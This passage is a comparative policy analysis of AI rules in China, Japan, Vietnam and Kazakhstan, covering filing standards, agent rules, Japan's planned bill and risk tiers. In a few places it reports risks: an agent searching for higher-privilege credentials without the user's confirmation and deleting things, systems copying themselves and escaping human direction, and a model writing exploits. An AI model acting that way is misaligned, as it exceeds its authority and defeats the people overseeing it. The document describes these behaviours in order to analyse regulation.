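Even if the test did include them, its format would be a poor fit. A pass rate suits small, frequent harms such as rude or biased answers, because reducing their number reduces the damage. But one working exploit is enough to break into a server, so a model that refused nine in ten requests for exploits would pass the test and still be dangerous. The question banks also don't give the model a browser, a code interpreter or a target, which testers use to find out what an agent can do.

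The standard does require some security engineering. Providers must check the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), audit the code they build on, watch for malicious inputs and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. They must reassess the model after an important update. A service used in critical infrastructure or automatic control needs protection suited to the risk. Most of these measures defend the model and its users against attackers, and would do less to protect a third party whose computers the model attacked.

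### A user count for companion services

Article 16 of the Interim Measures, in CYRILLA's English text, directs national authorities to write further rules "based on classification and grading". So far they have mostly written separate rules for particular kinds of product. One set, in force since 15 July 2026, covers human-like companion services and, unusually for Chinese AI rules, sets a numerical threshold.

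The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), they exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not aim to make users dependent on the service, and they must be able to warn users who rely on it too much. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

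A provider must send a security assessment to the provincial internet office if it has at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Other cases also require an assessment, but Southern Metropolis Daily doesn't list them. 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, for Economic Information Daily, that the rules also provide for algorithm filing.

Companies can check their user counts more easily than whether their service is the kind those counts apply to. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, 张 (2026) divides the definition into three required elements: imitation of a person, continuity and emotional interaction. She worries that a general chatbot can drift into the category, since people confide in assistants not designed as companions. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, has 382 million monthly users. If one in 3,820 treated it as a friend, there would be 100,000 such users. The published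 accounts don't make clear whether a provider should count only those users, everyone who opens the app, or nobody because the product is sold as an assistant.

Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen closed their features for user-made agents on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. The Peking University law professor Xue Jun told National Business Daily that the main reasons were the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks (宋 and 温, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*). He added that people differ on what counts as emotional. Vague wording in the Korean test favours developers, but in China it led companies to withdraw a feature, probably because they expected the regulator's reading to prevail over theirs.

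Few companion services have filed since then. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, 国家网信办 lists one as human-like.

### Agents: a policy, some standards and a test for phones

An agent offered to the public is usually also a generative AI service, so it goes through the same filing as a chatbot. The filing covers the text an agent produces but little of what it does. Since May 2026, Chinese authorities have started to address agents' actions, mostly in documents that don't bind companies.

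The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued the first, a set of implementation opinions, on 8 May. The opinions define agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in Sinocism's translation. The CAC named leaks of private data, unauthorised operation and malfunctioning behaviour as the risks of giving agents so much autonomy and access, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document guidelines. Much of it promotes agents, and it identifies 19 typical uses for them. The document sets no threshold above which a developer owes a safety duty.

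The GB/Z 185-2026 series of standards followed in the summer. It covers how agents identify themselves, find one another, exchange messages and call tools. 祝 (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*, reports that each agent would have an identity code and credentials that other systems can check. This could help an investigator find out whose agent entered a system, if the agent had presented its credentials. "GB/Z" marks a guidance document, which is weaker than even a recommended standard.

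On 6 November the industry ministry published a notice with firmer requirements that are triggered by hardware. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices that come with an agent already installed. Before such a device is licensed to connect to the network, the manufacturer must have the agent checked for compatibility with the device and assessed for fraud risk, according to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). The manufacturer must also report any major later change to the device and have it tested. The notice also covers permissions, data security and how agents carry out tasks. Manufacturers need an expert-reviewed plan for over-the-air updates, according to Xinhua's report on the notice.

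These are safety duties that don't depend on public opinion, but they fall on the device maker. A coding agent that runs on a rented server and isn't pre-installed on phones would go through none of these tests, although it may be able to do far more damage to other people's computers than an assistant that orders taxis.

On the same day, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute published a list of ten risks from agents, including autonomous action beyond the agent's authority. People's Daily Online's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) quotes the list's description of this risk, in which an agent searches for credentials with higher permissions without the user's confirmation and uses them to continue its task. There is no record of approval, and the agent may delete things or issue commands along the way. None of the other documents on agents describes in as much detail how an agent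 might get into a system by itself. The list is a research institute's warning and creates no duty.

Twenty organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Xiaomi, issued a pact on agents on 4 November with eight commitments, including better security and protection for users. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) reports that the signatories will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, which leaves enforcement largely to the companies. Beijing's city government plans to "explore" supervising agents by category and level of risk. Such a system could base safety duties on what an agent can reach, but for now the plan is only local.

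These documents appeared as Chinese companies were rapidly adopting agents. One survey in Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026) found that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. The article still lists unauthorised operation and loss of control over agents' behaviour among the obstacles to their use.

### The Cybersecurity Law, the safety framework and the missing AI law

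China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on algorithms, builds up computing power and training data, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article places no requirements on any model or company, so by itself it triggers no safety duty, but it gives ministries a statutory basis for later rules. The amendments also raised the highest fines under the law to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), so the Interim Measures' reference to that law has more serious consequences than it did in 2023.

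The dangers missing from the filing standard appear in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China's national computer emergency response centre published in September 2025 with the CAC's guidance. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it, and wider effects that follow from its use. The second group includes cyber misuse, such as using AI to automate attacks and to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The third includes loss of control, in which systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and escape human direction. The framework also proposes grading risk by the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. A binding rule based on that grading would make capability one of the factors that decide which systems carry safety duties, but the framework is guidance and companies are not legally required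 to follow it.

A general AI law might turn some of this into duties, and work on one is at an early stage. The State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster progress on "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day in May, assigns research and drafting to the responsible bodies, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. 陈 (2026) quotes both plans in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, for Legal Daily. On 3 November an official of the planning agency again promised to speed up the legislation, but China still had no dedicated national AI statute, as 覃 (2026) notes in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, for Caixin. Academic drafts are circulating, and English-language commentators sometimes mistake them for government bills.

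### A small public chatbot

Suppose a firm in Chengdu trains a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens and offers it free as a homework helper. Training it would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/16,000 of South Korea's compute threshold.

The service is open to the public, so Article 2 applies. The firm could argue that Article 17 does not apply because algebra has no influence on public opinion. But pupils can type anything and will also ask about history and politics, so the firm would be wise to file.

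It then has to do much the same tests as a company with a model a thousand times larger. The hand checks alone cover at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions. At a minute each, that is about 93 hours, or more than two weeks' work for one person, not counting the time needed to write the questions and compile the keyword list. Because the users are children, parents must also be able to limit how long their children spend on it.

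The firm could avoid most of this by dropping its own model and calling one that a larger company has filed. It would instead register locally and display the model's name and number. This option is attractive to a firm of this size, which helps explain why registrations have grown so quickly.

The duties make sense given the regulator's concern about false or inflammatory answers, even if they seem heavy for a small model that can't write working malware. A weak model can produce such answers just as a strong one can, and may do so more often.

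### A large model that stays inside its developer

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the Korean and Californian thresholds, and gives access only to its own researchers, who use it to write code and run experiments. During testing, the model proves very good at finding ways into computer networks.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts a company that uses a model only internally, because it offers no service to the public. The company doesn't need a security assessment or filing under the Measures, regardless of what the model can do or how many staff use it. The rules on AI companions and pre-installed agents don't apply either. If the company uses the model to train a smaller one and releases that as a chatbot, the filing covers the chatbot.

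China's trial measures on ethics review in science and technology may also apply to models still in the laboratory. Since December 2023, they have required outside expert review for certain kinds of research, including the development of models that can mobilise public opinion and of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. An official could argue that the second group includes an agent that controls real equipment, but it is much less clear that it includes a coding model on an internal server. The review also takes place before a research project begins, so it can't be relied on to detect an ability that appears during training.

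The exemption for models the public can't use was a reasonable choice for a regulator concerned with what citizens read, because such models won't spread rumours. They could still do harm if they acted on other people's computers, and the number of users doesn't measure that danger.

### Open weights for download

Finally, suppose the Hangzhou company publishes the model's weights for anyone to download but runs no app and sells no access. Lawyers could disagree about whether this counts as a service.

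On a narrow reading of Article 22, publishing a model's weights does not count as providing a generative AI service, because the weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. The national standard supports this reading. It defines a generative AI service as providing content generation to the public, and it mentions interactive and programmable interfaces as the forms the service takes. On a wider reading, "other means" in Article 22 includes giving the public everything it needs to generate content at home. The narrower reading fits the wording better, since a provider under Article 22 must itself provide generative services.

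The question comes up less often than one might expect, because the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also run chatbots or sell API access and have to file those services anyway. The standard applies its 90% pass rate to the model's output before filtering, so some of the safety training done for filing will also be in the weights if the company publishes the same version.

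Once the weights have been downloaded, the duties fall on whoever offers the model to the public in China. A company in Shenzhen that hosts the weights on its own servers may be able to use local registration if the model is already filed, because the CAC's notice allows for calling a filed model by means other than an interface. If the company has fine-tuned the weights, it is no longer calling the filed model directly and should expect to file its own version. The Chinese rules do not cover a user in another country who removes the model's refusals and runs it privately.

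A filing would not have shown what the model could do for such users. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, and nothing in the standard's list of 31 risks would have required Z.ai to run that experiment before publishing the weights.

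## Japan's law without a threshold

Japan's AI law treats all AI the same, from spam filters to the largest frontier models, and imposes no safety duties on any of it. Japan's parliament passed the law in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September 2025. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would add safety duties and a test for which AI carries them.

### A definition that covers everything

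In Japanese Law Translation's official English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), Article 2 defines AI-related technology by its function. The term covers technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, and the technology of information systems that use it to turn an input into an output. The definition doesn't mention compute, capability, field of use or number of users.

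The Act's broad definition suits its main purpose, which is to promote AI. A government that wants to fund research, share computers and train engineers has no reason to exclude small models. But the Act does not then single out some models for safety duties.

The definition of a covered company is just as broad. Under Article 7, a "utilization business operator" is anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in their business in some other way. The Korean bank that scores loan applicants with its own software can argue that it doesn't "provide" AI, but the Japanese definition would cover it because it uses AI in its business. The definition would also cover a developer that keeps its best model for its own staff.

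The Act has no express rule on foreign companies. *日本のAI法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) cites a minister's answer in the Diet that the Act applies to foreign businesses that direct their activities at people or companies in Japan, for instance by working in Japanese. The Act would cover the Toronto company if it sold a Japanese version of its chatbot.

### What companies owe and what the state can do

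Article 7 gives companies two duties, neither of which carries a penalty. A company is to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and it "must cooperate" with measures taken by national and local government. The second duty is worded more strongly, although some summaries describe both as duties to try. The Toronto company's only firm obligation is therefore to cooperate, and what that involves depends on what the government asks for.

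The government has three main tools. Article 13 requires it to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on the results. Article 25 allows the AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, to ask anyone for cooperation when it considers this particularly necessary.

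None of these provisions lets an official fine a company, order it to withdraw a model or search its offices. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to ignore the Act, because press reports suggest that the government may publish the names of companies it advises. Being named could hurt a bank or a retailer, but it would probably matter less to a developer with few Japanese customers.

### The 2024 plan to designate frontier models

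Japan came close to a much stricter law. In February 2024, Reuters reported in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* that the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) would propose rules with penalties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. That month, four lawyers and a law professor from a working group of the party's AI project team published a draft, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田, 生貝 and colleagues, 2024). Under the draft, the state would designate developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose".

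The drafters did not settle how large a model had to be for the law to cover it. They suggested measuring scale by the number of parameters or the training data, and judging purpose by whether the model was general-purpose. Combining parameters and training data could have produced something close to a compute threshold. The drafters also hadn't decided whether developers should have to notify the state first, whether to punish those who didn't, or whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) says the proposal was not meant for small models or start-ups.

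A designated developer would have had seven duties, which the drafters took from the voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government:

- testing AI in especially risky areas, using both its own staff and outsiders;
- sharing information about risks with other companies and the government;
- investing in security to protect unreleased model weights;
- having third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
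- telling users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- publishing what its AI can and can't do;
- supporting research on the risks to society.

Industry would have written the detailed standards, such as how often to test. The developer would have reported regularly to the state or a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI). After a breach or an incident, officials could have demanded information and inspected the premises. The draft provided for fines and criminal penalties but left the amounts blank.

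殿村 and colleagues described two situations in which voluntary rules would fail. In the first, something goes wrong with an American or European model, and its developer gives details first to the authorities that can compel an answer, so Japan learns less, and later. In the second, a company from a country outside the international frameworks offers a model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security.

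### Why the government chose promotion

By April 2024 the LDP's project team had put voluntary action first. The party's (自由民主党) white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), called for soft law with only the minimum necessary binding law, and for making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. A Cabinet Office (内閣府) discussion paper published in May still had a separate section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI, but the Act does not include that category.

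The government justified its bill partly by pointing to Japan's weak position in AI. According to the official summary, 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案* (2025), private investment in AI in 2023 was about $700 million in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56% in China. The summary reported that 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. Those last two figures could equally have supported the stricter draft, but the government concluded that existing criminal and sector laws, plus a new law to promote AI, would be enough.

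Events abroad had also weakened the case for the 2024 draft, which had argued that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules while Japan relied on guidelines. The US government revoked its 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, a month before the Japanese cabinet approved its bill.

The government knew about the dangers that frontier laws are meant to address. Its advisers' interim report of February 2025, the *中間とりまとめ*, mentions the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to carry out cyberattacks.

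### The texts that fill the gap

Since the Act says so little about how companies should behave, they have to look to several other texts, none of which binds them.

| Text | Issued by | How a company comes under it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Plan, second version | Cabinet, July 2026 | It doesn't; the plan directs the government |
| Guidelines under Article 13 | AI Strategic Headquarters, December 2025 | By developing or using AI |
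| AI business guidelines, version 1.2 | Communications and industry ministries, March 2026 | By developing, providing or using AI |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct and reporting framework | G7, 2023; reporting since February 2025 | By choosing to take part |

The Article 13 guidelines recommend that companies oversee AI throughout its life cycle, be open about training data and the system's limits, identify and reduce the risk of criminal misuse, plan for breakdowns, and take account of the people whose data they use. Companies decide how much to do based on their AI's purpose and their own role in society. The guidelines deliberately set no absolute standard, so two developers with equally capable models could test them very differently and both claim to have followed the advice.

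The business guidelines are more practical, and version 1.2 added an analysis of the risks of AI agents and of "physical AI" such as robots. On 30 October 2026 the communications ministry began work on the next version, which it expects to publish by March 2027. 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026) reports that the draft would set out separate measures for developers, providers and users, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs and stopping it when it behaves abnormally. Both measures would help against an agent that looks for a way into other systems, but companies are not required to follow them.

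The Hiroshima Process, which Japan launched in 2023 as chair of the G7, is the only one of the four aimed specifically at "advanced AI systems". Its code of conduct is for organisations that develop such systems, and since February 2025 they have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how they follow it. The framework sets no compute threshold, and no official designates which developers it covers. In practice, an organisation identifies itself as a developer of advanced AI by submitting a report.

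Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese companies, published reports in the first round in April 2025, and 24 had responded by December, according to One Asia Lawyers Group. The reports let outsiders compare what developers say they do. But the missing reports are probably the most interesting, because a developer with poor safeguards has little reason to volunteer one. 殿村 and colleagues warned about this gap when they described a company from outside the framework.

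### How the government has used its powers

In January 2026 the government opened an inquiry into the image tool of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people had used to make sexualised pictures of real people. The case fits Article 16 well because the tool's misuse had already infringed people's rights. A model that could help an attacker but hasn't yet done so is harder to fit under the article. A member of a government working group asked whether officials can request a report when harm is only feared, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

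Some companies have not cooperated, as officials acknowledged in an outline they gave the working group on 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) describes the outline in detail. The officials named neither the companies nor the inquiries, so it is unclear whether the Grok inquiry was among them. Article 7 required the companies to cooperate, but the government could not penalize them for refusing.

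### Is the voluntary approach good enough?

Supporters of the voluntary approach value its speed. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute describes the aim as "agile governance", in which the government avoids overly strict rules in advance and keeps adjusting its rules as technology and society change. The Basic Plan shows that this can work, since the cabinet adopted the first version on 23 December 2025 and replaced it less than seven months later, after AI agents had spread rapidly. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the new plan was also drafted in response to the danger of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In South Korea, by contrast, the ministry's notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duties was still a draft seven months after the Act took effect.

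Google made a related argument to the working group, advising against a rigid approach to frontier AI and against duties that apply before a company offers its AI. Existing laws also cover much of the harm. Using a chatbot to commit fraud is a crime, whatever model it runs on, and the industry ministry has published a guide to how current liability law applies when AI injures a third party.

Anthropic's Japanese arm told the same group that voluntary efforts by AI developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models, with binding duties to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. Anthropic already has to meet similar requirements elsewhere, so a Japanese law would burden it less than it would a newcomer. The refusals to cooperate still support its argument. Guidelines can change quickly,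 but they don't force a developer to respond when an official needs its records after an attack.

A member of the working group pointed out that Japan's sector laws mostly regulate how businesses use technology, so no existing law covers developers when they are training and experimenting with a model.

### The bill outlined in November 2026

The working group first met on 28 October 2026. Its seven members include 殿村, 岡田 and 生貝, three of the five people who wrote the 2024 draft. On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The duties are not yet law, but the government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.

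The outline of 18 November explains how officials want to choose which AI to cover. They would keep existing laws and guidelines for most AI and most risks, and legislate only where three conditions are met:

- The AI must be capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm.
- The risk must be misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, or unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupts society.
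- People must use the service in Japan "to a certain degree", wherever the provider is based.

As in South Korea, every condition must be met, but the outline does not include a compute threshold. Officials compared the EU's compute threshold with California's, and a member argued that the compute needed would keep falling, so the law should also use a measure of capability. The choice could determine whether the law covers Chinese developers. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) lists DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies in scope. If the law is meant to cover DeepSeek, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be too high, because pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only about a tenth of that.

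A covered provider would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. Officials could recommend further measures and then order them. Under the outline, a company would face a penalty only for failing to report or disobeying the government, not directly for poor safety work. Similarly, a South Korean developer can be fined only after ignoring an order. Faisal gives the maximum fine as 100 million yen (about $628,000), roughly 30 times the South Korean maximum. Faisal also reports on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year.

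Companies that only build on someone else's AI would mostly be exempt from the duties, because officials think the upstream provider should make it safe. The Busan firm could rely on this if the Toronto company were covered. The position is less clear for a Japanese company that hosts an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on its own servers. The outline exempts downstream companies because the law is supposed to have already secured the safety of the AI they use, but that may not be true if the original developer offers no service in Japan.

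The outline also leaves unclear whether the duties cover unreleased models. It places the duties on providers of AI services, which suggests that a model used only by its developer's staff would be exempt. But *日本拟修改人工智能法* (IT之家, 2026), citing the Kyodo news agency, describes the duties as falling on companies that "develop and operate" highly capable AI. If the final bill uses that wording, it could cover a model before anyone outside the company has used it, unless the condition about use in Japan excludes it.

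## Laws that sort systems by risk in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan

Vietnam already has binding duties of the kind Japan is still drafting, and which systems carry them depends on each system's risk tier. The National Assembly passed the AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law has no compute threshold. The provider (the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name) chooses the tier itself before release.

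### Vietnam's three tiers

Article 9, as translated in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), defines the tiers by what a system could do to people:

- A high-risk system can cause significant damage to life, health, the rights and legitimate interests of people or organisations, national or public interests, or national security.
- A medium-risk system can confuse, influence or manipulate users because they don't realise that they are dealing with AI or with something AI generated.
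- A low-risk system is anything else.

The sorting criteria are a system's effect on human rights, safety and security, its sector of use, and its number of users and scale of impact.

The medium tier concerns deception and isn't a milder version of the high tier. A system that could do moderate damage to other people's computers without deceiving anyone would therefore be low-risk.

Under Article 6 of Vietnam's Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026, a system is high-risk only if it is on a list issued by the prime minister, as Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins also concludes, in *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), that only listed systems carry the heavier duties. The list narrows the high-risk tier and spares providers from guessing what "significant damage" means, but it leaves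 out any dangerous system that isn't listed. For example, a capable coding agent might well meet the definition of high risk, since an agent that disabled a hospital's network would endanger patients, but it would carry the heavier duties only if it were on the list.

### The prime minister's list

Vietnam's Prime Minister issued *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 30 June 2026, and it took effect on 15 August. The list has 46 entries in six sectors. Systems under a few of these entries, including four on ethnic affairs and religion, need a certificate from an outside body before use.

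| Sector | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Changing traffic signals without a person's approval |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Stopping someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud |
| Education | 3 | Marking exams that officially rank learners |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | Making the final decision on a large loan |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in certain civil cases |

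The entries are much narrower than South Korea's ten fields. The healthcare entries cover surgical robots but not software that reads X-rays, and no entry names hiring or the national electricity grid.

Many entries also apply only if no person approves what the system does. The lending entry, for instance, covers software only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves that decision, and the loan reaches a size set by the State Bank of Vietnam. A bank could take its software off the list by having an officer sign each decision, though the word "independent" gives an official some grounds to object if the officer signs without reviewing the decision.

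This focus on human approval follows from the decree's criteria for high risk. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, these criteria include how automated a system is and how easily a person can intervene. Much of the list therefore tests for autonomy, but only within particular jobs, so a system that acts alone is high-risk if it dispatches trains but not if it writes software.

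In Vietnam, a company becomes a provider by putting a system into service under its own name. A Vietnamese bank that builds its own loan-scoring software therefore has a weaker case for exemption than the Korean bank that "provides" only loans. It could still cite the decree's exceptions for some internal systems, but the lending entry would achieve little if those exceptions covered every bank's own software.

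### What each tier requires

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Choose the tier | Choose the tier, prepare a file justifying it and notify the science ministry | The same, plus a conformity assessment |
| In operation | Explain the system if officials see signs of a violation or of harm to people's rights | Explain its purpose, workings, main inputs and safety measures when officials ask | Manage risks and data quality, keep documents and logs, and make human intervention possible |
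| Official checks | After incidents or complaints, or when officials need assurance of safety | Through reports, sample tests or independent assessment | Periodic inspections |

A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets the requirements for the high tier. Where the list doesn't require outside certification, the provider can do the check itself or hire an assessor, and must repeat it after a significant change. A provider can assess its own software for landing aircraft but not software that stops benefits, which is odd, though aviation presumably has its own certification rules. In May, VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) warned that nobody yet knew which organisations were licensed to carry out assessments.

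Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, the provider also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) notes that the decree doesn't clarify how the second rule applies to cross-border services. This uncertainty will affect few companies because so few entries need certification.

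The high tier also changes who pays for damage. If a listed system harms someone even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim. The deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to that.

Unlike most of the safety duties, those for serious incidents apply regardless of tier. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The decree sets reporting deadlines, counted from when the company confirms the incident. According to Viet An Law, these are 72 hours for emergencies and "loss of control", and five working days for other serious incidents. The company must then report on the remedy within 15 days of its preliminary report. If the Toronto company confirmed at 9 a.m. on a Monday that it had lost control of an agent,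 its first report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, two days later than in South Korea. The government had considered tighter deadlines, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

It is less clear whether a company must report a near miss. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes events "likely to cause" significant damage, but Viet An Law's summary of the decree lists only actual consequences, such as deaths, major property damage and disrupted public services.

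### The transition dates

Systems already running when Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are used in healthcare, education or finance. The prime minister's decision gives the same two deadlines to listed systems that were running before 15 August 2026. But a listed system launched in the six months from that date must comply before 1 March 2027, even if it is used in healthcare, education or finance. Officials can still suspend a system during the transition if they find it risks serious damage.

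According to Viet An Law, companies using the transition period had to submit a notice and a compliance plan to the ministry through a new government portal by 30 June 2026. On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had not launched and that the government had announced no other way to submit them.

### General-purpose models

The Vietnamese law creates no duties specific to general-purpose models. In Articles 16 and 18, the state commits to investing in them and supporting research, especially on models for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. Article 25 also provides for helping companies develop foundation models. The decree confirms that the tiers apply to systems, and to a model only as a component of a particular system.

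The earlier 2025 Law on Digital Technology Industry had a separate "high-impact" category for AI. Article 33 of the new law repeals that law's entire chapter on AI, and none of the three new tiers replaces that category. The number of users and the scale of impact remain criteria for classifying systems, but a system with a vast number of users isn't high-risk unless it is on the list.

The treatment of unreleased models also changed during drafting. *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025), an October 2025 draft of the law, would have exempted certain training, research and testing done entirely in-house. The final text has no such exemption and covers research and development in Vietnam. But a provider chooses a risk tier only before it puts a system into service, so a model that stays in the laboratory has no tier. Its developer could still have to report an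 incident if it ran the model as an agent and the model caused serious damage, because the reporting duty falls on developers as well as providers.

### A coding assistant from Toronto

Suppose the Toronto company offers its model in Vietnam as a general-purpose assistant that answers questions, generates images, and writes and runs code. The law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam. In *Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law*, Dang and Thai interpret this to include foreign companies that provide a system there but developed it entirely abroad.

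That reading might not help if the company had no Vietnamese customers but its agent did damage in Vietnam. The October draft expressly covered activities that affected users or organisations in Vietnam, but the final text left those words out.

The company first checks the prime minister's list. No entry describes a general assistant or a coding tool, so the assistant isn't high-risk, even though it can run code.

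Choosing between medium and low is harder, but medium is safer. The company could argue for low because its sign-in page tells users that they are talking to an AI. But the medium tier also covers content that people don't recognise as generated, and the law's definition of a user includes anyone who uses a system's output. Someone who receives one of the assistant's images by email could mistake it for a photograph. The decree's exceptions for office-support tools and technical editing might cover a version that only corrects spelling, but they fit badly with a public service that creates new images.

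If the company classifies the assistant as medium risk, it must prepare a file on the assistant's purpose, users, main input data and safety measures, and notify the ministry. It generally doesn't have to disclose source code or model parameters. The portal then issues an identification code automatically, without an official approving the classification. If the company chooses low risk, it doesn't have to prepare the file or notify the ministry, but it must still mark the assistant's images and tell users they are dealing with AI. Neither classification requires the company to test whether the assistant can break into a computer.

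A wrong classification could go unnoticed for a long time, particularly if the company chooses low risk. The ministry is then not told that the assistant exists, and it will normally look at a low-risk system only after an incident or a complaint. If the error comes to light, it will probably be because someone fooled by a generated image complains or a business customer asks for the identification code. Officials can then order the company to reclassify the assistant and supply the missing file, or suspend its use. The company is legally responsible for classifying the assistant correctly, so it may also face a penalty.

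A serious incident can oblige a provider to reconsider a system's tier, but it can't make an unlisted system high-risk. If the assistant destroyed a hospital's records, it would still be correctly classified as medium-risk until the prime minister changed the list. Officials could act before then, because Article 12 allows them to demand the suspension or recall of a system in any tier.

A customer can change the assistant's risk tier by using it for a listed purpose. Suppose a firm in Da Nang connects it to the controls of a road tunnel, where its commands take effect immediately. The transport part of the list covers that use, so the firm must work with the Toronto company to reclassify the system. If the firm sells the product under its own name, it becomes the provider and must meet the high-risk duties itself. Viet An Law similarly warns start-ups about building on models from OpenAI,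 Anthropic or Google.

Officials don't seem to have settled which tier existing assistants belong in either. In August 2026, police in the southern city of Dong Nai issued *Tài liệu hướng dẫn sử dụng trí tuệ nhân tạo (AI)*, a guide for government staff. It names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude as "public AI" and forbids staff to enter state secrets into them, but it doesn't assign any of them a tier. It also uses the Act's broad definition of high risk without mentioning that a high-risk system must also be on the list.

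### Kazakhstan's risk classes

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to EY (2025). Article 17 sorts systems by both risk and autonomy, according to the unofficial translation of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

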